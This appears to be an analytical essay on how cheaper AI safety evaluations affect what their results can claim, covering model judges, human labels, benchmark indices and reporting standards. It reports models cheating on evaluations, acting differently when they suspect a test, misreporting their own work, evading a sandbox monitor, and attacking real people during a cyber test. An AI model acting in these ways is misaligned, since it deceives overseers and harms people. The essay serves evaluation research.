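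Even trials with people are getting harder to interpret. When METR tried to repeat its study of how AI affects software developers' speed, some developers declined to take part, or left out tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they didn't want to work without it. The data therefore probably understated the benefit of AI. Many developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on a single task a poor measure of speed. Higher pay might persuade more developers to work without AI, but it wouldn't make time per task a better measure.

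Testing an AI system's persuasiveness in a short trial with volunteers is cheap, but testing it in a realistic covert influence campaign would require deceiving people who had not agreed to take part. If an ethics board approved a realistic design and developers still didn't pay for it, their priorities would explain the missing measurements better than the lack of a usable test.

Finally, developers can sometimes avoid an expensive measurement by assuming the worst. Anthropic finds it difficult to say with confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, so it applies the safeguards it would use if the model could. This can be safer than waiting for a trial, but it makes the quality of the safeguards more important. Assuming the worst is also less useful at the next threshold, where a developer again has to decide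 whether the model has crossed it. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed it, but asks what result would have changed Anthropic's conclusion and doubts that the current method would detect a sudden jump in ability beforehand. If Anthropic specified such a result in advance, outsiders could judge whether another $50,000 of expert time was likely to matter.

For large developers, a lack of time and valid tests explains the gaps in safety measurement better than a lack of money does. Money is a more plausible constraint for outside evaluators, who depend on funding from developers, donors or governments.

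### Who pays for evaluation

Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5.1 evaluations itself and contracted outside companies to test the safeguards. METR, which asks for donations on its website, assessed Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 under unpaid agreements.

Evaluators that work without payment from a developer can still depend on it. Even with outside funding, they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. METR wrote the first drafts of its summaries, but Anthropic could review and edit them before METR approved the final versions. Anthropic also supplied much of the evidence.

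Governments can provide money and some bargaining power. The UK government announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became AISI, and in 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the US institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These start-up sums give a sense of scale but are not a guide to the institutes' current budgets. AISI's tests for the GPT-6 Astra card included alignment and how easily people could monitor the model. Customers have less reason to demand results in these areas than in coding.

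The European Union sets expectations for evaluation resources without specifying a budget. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter are expected to give evaluation teams qualified staff, suitable access to the model, enough computing power and engineering support, and adequate time, for example at least 20 business days for most test methods and serious risks. They are also expected to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

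METR had ten days with Mythos 5.1, half of the 20 days mentioned in the code, and SecureBio took 15 business days from first access to final report. Neither case shows that a developer broke the code, since the 20 days are an example and the developers' own teams may have had longer. METR also described its assessment as preliminary.

Twenty business days would be ample for a set of automated tests and workable for a two-day exercise with experts the evaluator had already recruited. But the table's study of chatbot users would take up all four weeks, leaving no time to analyse the results. To encourage studies like that, regulators would need to require work that continues after release, or let evaluators start much earlier.

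## What a cheaper evaluation can credibly claim

"The judge flagged 12.5% of these answers" and "the model gives harmful medical advice 10% of the time" can both come from the same test, but the second requires many more assumptions. Cutting the cost of an evaluation makes some of those assumptions harder to justify and doesn't affect others.

### Five claims from one test

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 health questions at random from its users' conversations and has a new model answer them. A model judge flags 12.5% of the answers as harmful. Physicians label another 200 answers, drawn the same way, and using their labels to correct the judge's figure gives an estimate of 10%. The table lists five claims the developer might make, from weakest to strongest.

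| Claim | What has to be true | Effect of cutting costs |
|---|---|---|
| The judge flagged 12.5% of these answers | The records are complete and identify the judge's version | None |
| Physicians would call about 10% of these answers harmful | The labelled answers are a random sample, and the judge treated them like the rest | Large, because the judge replaces most of the labels |
| Physicians would call about 10% of the model's answers to all such questions harmful | The questions are a random sample of real ones, and the model has not changed | Large if the evaluator uses a shortened test, invented questions or an older model's labels |
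| The model gives harmful medical advice about 10% of the time | Physicians can recognise harm, and the model behaves in the test as it does with patients | Large if the raters are less qualified or the test covers only what a judge can score |
| The model is safe enough to release | The tests cover the serious dangers, the safeguards work and the remaining risk is acceptable | Indirect, through the tests that the evaluator skips |

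Extending the result from these answers to all answers of the same kind adds very little sampling error. With ordinary prediction-powered inference, the margin of error rises from about 3.5 points to 3.6. Getting questions that represent real use is the hard part, as it is with rare failures.

Inferring actual harm from physicians' opinions is a bigger step. Chen and colleagues define the quantity that these corrections estimate as the average human label. If the physicians are wrong, the corrected estimate will be wrong too, even if it is precise.

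### Three views of a corrected estimate

Supporters of corrected estimates can argue that these estimates support the same claim as human labels at a lower cost. Ordinary prediction-powered inference is right on average however bad the judge is, as long as people label a random sample of answers, and an evaluation with no judge needs a random sample too. The interval includes the uncertainty in the correction. In the example, 200 physician labels give a margin of 4.2 points alone and 3.1 points with the tuned correction, so leaving out the judge would waste expensive labels.

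A sceptic could reply that using the judge requires readers to trust assumptions instead of labels. Readers can inspect human labels and dispute them, but they can't tell from "10%, plus or minus 3.1 points" whether the raters skipped the longest answers, whether the judge changed during the study, or whether the evaluator stopped buying labels when the result looked good.

Stopping early can make an evaluation much less reliable. If an evaluator calculates a 95% interval after every 40 labels, up to 200, at least one of the five intervals will miss the true rate about 14% of the time. Someone who stops at the first reassuring interval can exploit this. Fixing the number of labels in advance prevents it, as do methods designed for continuous checking. Skipped answers and early stopping can also spoil an all-human evaluation, so only one of the three assumptions is new, the need for a stable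 judge.

Others would say that this argument focuses on the wrong error. Reducing the margin from 4.2 to 3.1 points helps little if the model behaves quite differently outside the test, or if the test measures something other than safety. On this view, the next dollar should go to improving construct validity, and better statistics may even do harm by making a poor measurement look rigorous.

### A judge that changes halfway through

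Suppose 10% of the 10,000 answers are harmful, and the judge's provider updates it after it has scored 5,000 of them. The old version flags 80% of harmful answers and 5% of acceptable ones, or 12.5% of all answers. The new version flags 90% of harmful answers and 10% of acceptable ones, or 18% of all answers. The average across the study is 15.25%. If the evaluator compared the physicians' labels only with the old version's scores, the correction would subtract 2.5 points and give 12.75% instead of 10%.

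The correction would still have worked if the labelled answers had been spread at random across the whole study. Each version would then have scored half of them, the average error would have been 5.25 points, and the estimate would have been 10%.

The evaluator can also rescore all 10,200 answers with one version of the judge, which costs $102 at a cent per score. The physicians' labels remain valid because they don't depend on the judge. The sceptic is right that the estimate depends on a stable judge, but an evaluator who notices the change can correct it cheaply.

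### A model trained against the judge

If developers use a model judge to train a model as well as to test it, the model may learn to avoid being flagged without becoming safer. Suppose the new model still gives harmful answers 10% of the time, but the judge now flags only 20% of them, along with 2% of acceptable answers.

| Method | Estimated rate of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | 3.8% |
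| Prediction-powered inference with the old model's labels | 1.3% |
| Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates | Below zero |
| Prediction-powered inference with fresh labels | 10% on average |

Reusing old labels gives a worse result than making no correction. An evaluator who saw a negative rate would at least know something was wrong, whereas 1.3% looks like a good result.

With 200 fresh labels, the corrected estimate is still valid and the evaluator can make the same claim as before, but using the judge saves almost nothing. The 200 labels and the judge together are now about as precise as 217 labels alone, down from 366 before the model learned to write harmful answers that the judge accepts. If physicians' ratings also helped to train the model, it may have learned to make harmful answers look acceptable to physicians, in which case their fresh labels would miss those answers too.

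The evaluator should also know what other parts of the evaluation the tested model has worked on. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank report, says that developers used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug their own evaluation infrastructure, which would give a misaligned model a chance to sabotage it. Human labels can correct for a compromised judge, but not if the same model influenced which answers people saw.

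### Wrong answers that raters miss

Suppose the judge is perfect, but the raters are non-specialists who notice only 60% of harmful answers. If the model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, the raters' labels put the rate at 6%. The judge correctly flags 10% and agrees with the raters on 96% of answers. Using the raters' labels to correct the judge's estimate then changes it from the true rate of 10% to 6%.

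With 864 of these labels and no judge, the interval would be about 4.4% to 7.6%, which excludes the true rate. This case is the best argument for worrying about validity first, because the all-human evaluation fails as well as the cheaper one.

The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes nearly dismissing an automated grader's correct verdict. The grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's work as cheating. After skimming the work, peralice suspected false alarms because the model's explanations sounded reasonable. Closer reading showed that the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference mattered, so a human label based on the skim would have been wrong.

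An expert audit can detect the problem at moderate cost. In the example, about 4.3% of the answers the raters passed are harmful. A physician who checked 100 of the passed answers would have a 99% chance of finding at least one harmful one. At the earlier prices, this would cost about $4,000 before set-up.

When even good experts can't reliably spot mistakes, the evaluator could estimate how many they miss by planting answers with known errors among the real ones. If raters catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is about 60%, and dividing the 6% error rate they report by 60% recovers the true 10%. But with only 50 planted errors, the detection rate could plausibly be from 46% to 74%, which puts the corrected error rate between 8% and 13% before allowing for other uncertainty. Planted errors may also be easier to notice than the model's own, which would make the corrected rate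 too low.

### Scores that miss the property

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single index of capability. Two models can tie on the index and still differ greatly at a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports how six models did on tasks from Epoch's own work. People graded the results by hand against the standard for employees, which none of the models met. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly tied on the index.

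An average over different skills can easily produce such a tie. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares the two companies' previous models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. More benchmark questions would make these averages more precise, but no better at predicting performance on a particular job.

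Hand-graded scores need careful interpretation too. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), both of those previous models met 65% of the requirements. But Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if an employee had submitted it, so the score does not mean they completed 65% of the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who checked only whether the experiment had a clear result would have missed the mistake.

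Epoch's tasks are also a narrow sample of work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. An evaluator can defend a claim that one model is better at Epoch's tasks, but would need a much broader sample of jobs to claim that it is better at real work.

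Cheating is another problem for safety tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in the test environment can appear to have a skill it lacks. An automated judge that sees only the final output would probably count this as a success, and so would a physician or engineer who saw only that output.

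### When the model suspects a test

In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this without changing what it does. Anthropic's 43% figure for the same model, discussed earlier, is lower partly because it counts only cases where awareness seemed to affect a choice.

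The high rate still makes the effect hard to measure, because only about 40 in 1,000 runs would contain no such suspicion. If the model misbehaved in 10% of those 40, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. Those runs might also be unusual in other ways.

A better method is to change what the model is told about the test and compare its behaviour. peralice did this with a task that tempted models to cheat, adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative.

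If the effect is real, it is much bigger than the sampling errors that evaluators pay to reduce. Measuring the 7% rate to within 1 point would take about 2,500 labels, which would cost $12,500 at $5 each. Detecting the difference between 34% and 7% takes about 31 runs with the added line and 31 without it. Labeling these 62 runs would cost $310, or about $5,900 if each run also needed $90 of computing. An evaluator should usually run this comparison before paying for a narrower interval.

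For one kind of hint only, the comparison measures how far the model's behaviour stays the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, which Cheema calls evaluation invariance. It can't establish how the model behaves when it is confident that a situation is real.

Misbehaviour in a test is stronger evidence than good behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which the model tried to attack real people outside AISI's cyber test. In replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model thinks nothing is real. This is sensible because a model that wrongly decides it is in a simulation can do real damage.

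A clean result needs more support. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed sabotage in four models and also tested whether the models could tell the evaluation from real use. Without the second test, readers would have little idea whether the models were trustworthy or only behaved well because they recognised the evaluation.

### From a safety property to a release decision

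Even a valid measurement of one property cannot settle most of a release decision. Anthropic's August argument that misalignment poses little risk has eight main claims, one of which is that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. A low failure rate could support parts of this argument, but no number of labels can establish that the company has thought of every important threat.

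METR's researchers examined that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as a best guess, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". These conclusions are compatible because the reviewers agreed mainly on the basis of the models' limited capabilities, rather than safeguards or alignment training.

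Invented numbers can illustrate why this matters for later models. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, a 1% chance that it would then be capable of causing a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. The risk is 0.1%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being that capable, the risk rises to 5%, even if it gets the same results on every behavioural test. A safety claim that relies on limited capabilities should therefore expire when capabilities improve.

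The reviewers describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similarly divided conclusion on another danger. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Developers should defend the claim that risk is low separately from the claim that a model is below the threshold.

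### What a report should disclose

Readers can assess a result only if they know how the evaluator produced it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts and settled on 28 criteria. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets fully and half a point for each it meets partly. The table pairs some of these criteria with further details that would help readers assess a result from a model judge.

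| Subject | STREAM asks for | Useful addition for a judge-assisted result |
|---|---|---|
| People | Who the graders were, how they graded and how often they agreed | Time per label, and whether they could use AI |
| Items | How many items, and how the evaluator chose any subset | How many the judge scored, how many people labelled, and how the evaluator chose those |
| Judge | Which model, how it graded, and whether anyone compared it with people or other judges | Missed failures and false alarms on the model being tested, and any use of the judge in training |
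| Uncertainty | Measures of uncertainty and the number of runs | The correction method and the rule for stopping |
| Time | How long the developer allowed for interpreting results before deployment | Dates of testing, and any change to the model or judge |
| Conclusion | Which results would count as strong evidence for or against a dangerous capability | Which of the five claims the result supports |

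STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could score full marks for clearly describing a bad evaluation, although readers would then have the information they need to criticise it. The standard does not fully cover red-teaming or uplift trials, but most of its criteria would apply easily to other benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues find that many of them take only a few sentences to meet, so the effort involved is a poor reason to omit them.

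The criterion about strong evidence is especially useful if the evaluator applies it to the interval. In one of STREAM's examples, a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting. On a test of 48 questions, as in another of its examples, a score of 57% would have an interval from about 43% to 71%. The whole interval would fall below 60% only if the model scored about 45% or lower.

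Announcing such limits in advance would also answer Mowshowitz's question about Anthropic's higher biology threshold. No plan in the Mythos 5.2 exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and readers don't know whether Anthropic would have acted at a score of 4 or only at 8.

Evaluators should also say which runs a success rate includes. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, says that 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts to leave a weakly protected simulated sandbox succeeded without alerting a monitor. This excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Counting every run gives about 16%. The 45% figure is more useful for assessing the monitor, and the 16% for estimating how often the model would both attempt to escape and succeed undetected in that test.

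When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving them to an independent organisation, which can then vouch for them in the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes close to this arrangement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR disclosed this and listed what it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's interpretation, but they know how much of the conclusion they can't check.

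### A model statement

A short, defensible statement for the health example at the start of this section could read as follows. The details about people and dates are invented.

> From November 2 to 9, 2026, Model X answered 10,200 English-language health questions drawn at random from the previous month's user conversations. One fixed version of a model judge scored every answer and flagged 12.5% as harmful. Ten practising physicians labelled a random 200 of the answers, taking a median of 15 minutes each, without AI help or access to the judge's scores. The judge flagged 16 of the 20 answers the physicians considered harmful and 9 of the other 180. Using tuned prediction-powered inference, the evaluators estimate that physicians would consider 10% of Model X's answers to such questions harmful (95% interval: 7% to 13%). The evaluators set the number of labels in advance, and the developer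 did not use this judge in training. The test did not cover long conversations or deliberate attacks, and the evaluators did not check whether Model X behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. This result alone does not establish that Model X is safe to release.

The statement covers only how physicians would label all such answers. To claim that the model gives harmful advice 10% of the time, the evaluators would also need evidence that the physicians rarely miss harm and that the model behaves the same way outside the test. If the physicians had labelled only the shorter answers, even the 10% estimate would be unreliable. In that case, the evaluators should report the judge's 12.5% and the physicians' results separately, and state that each applies only to the answers scored.
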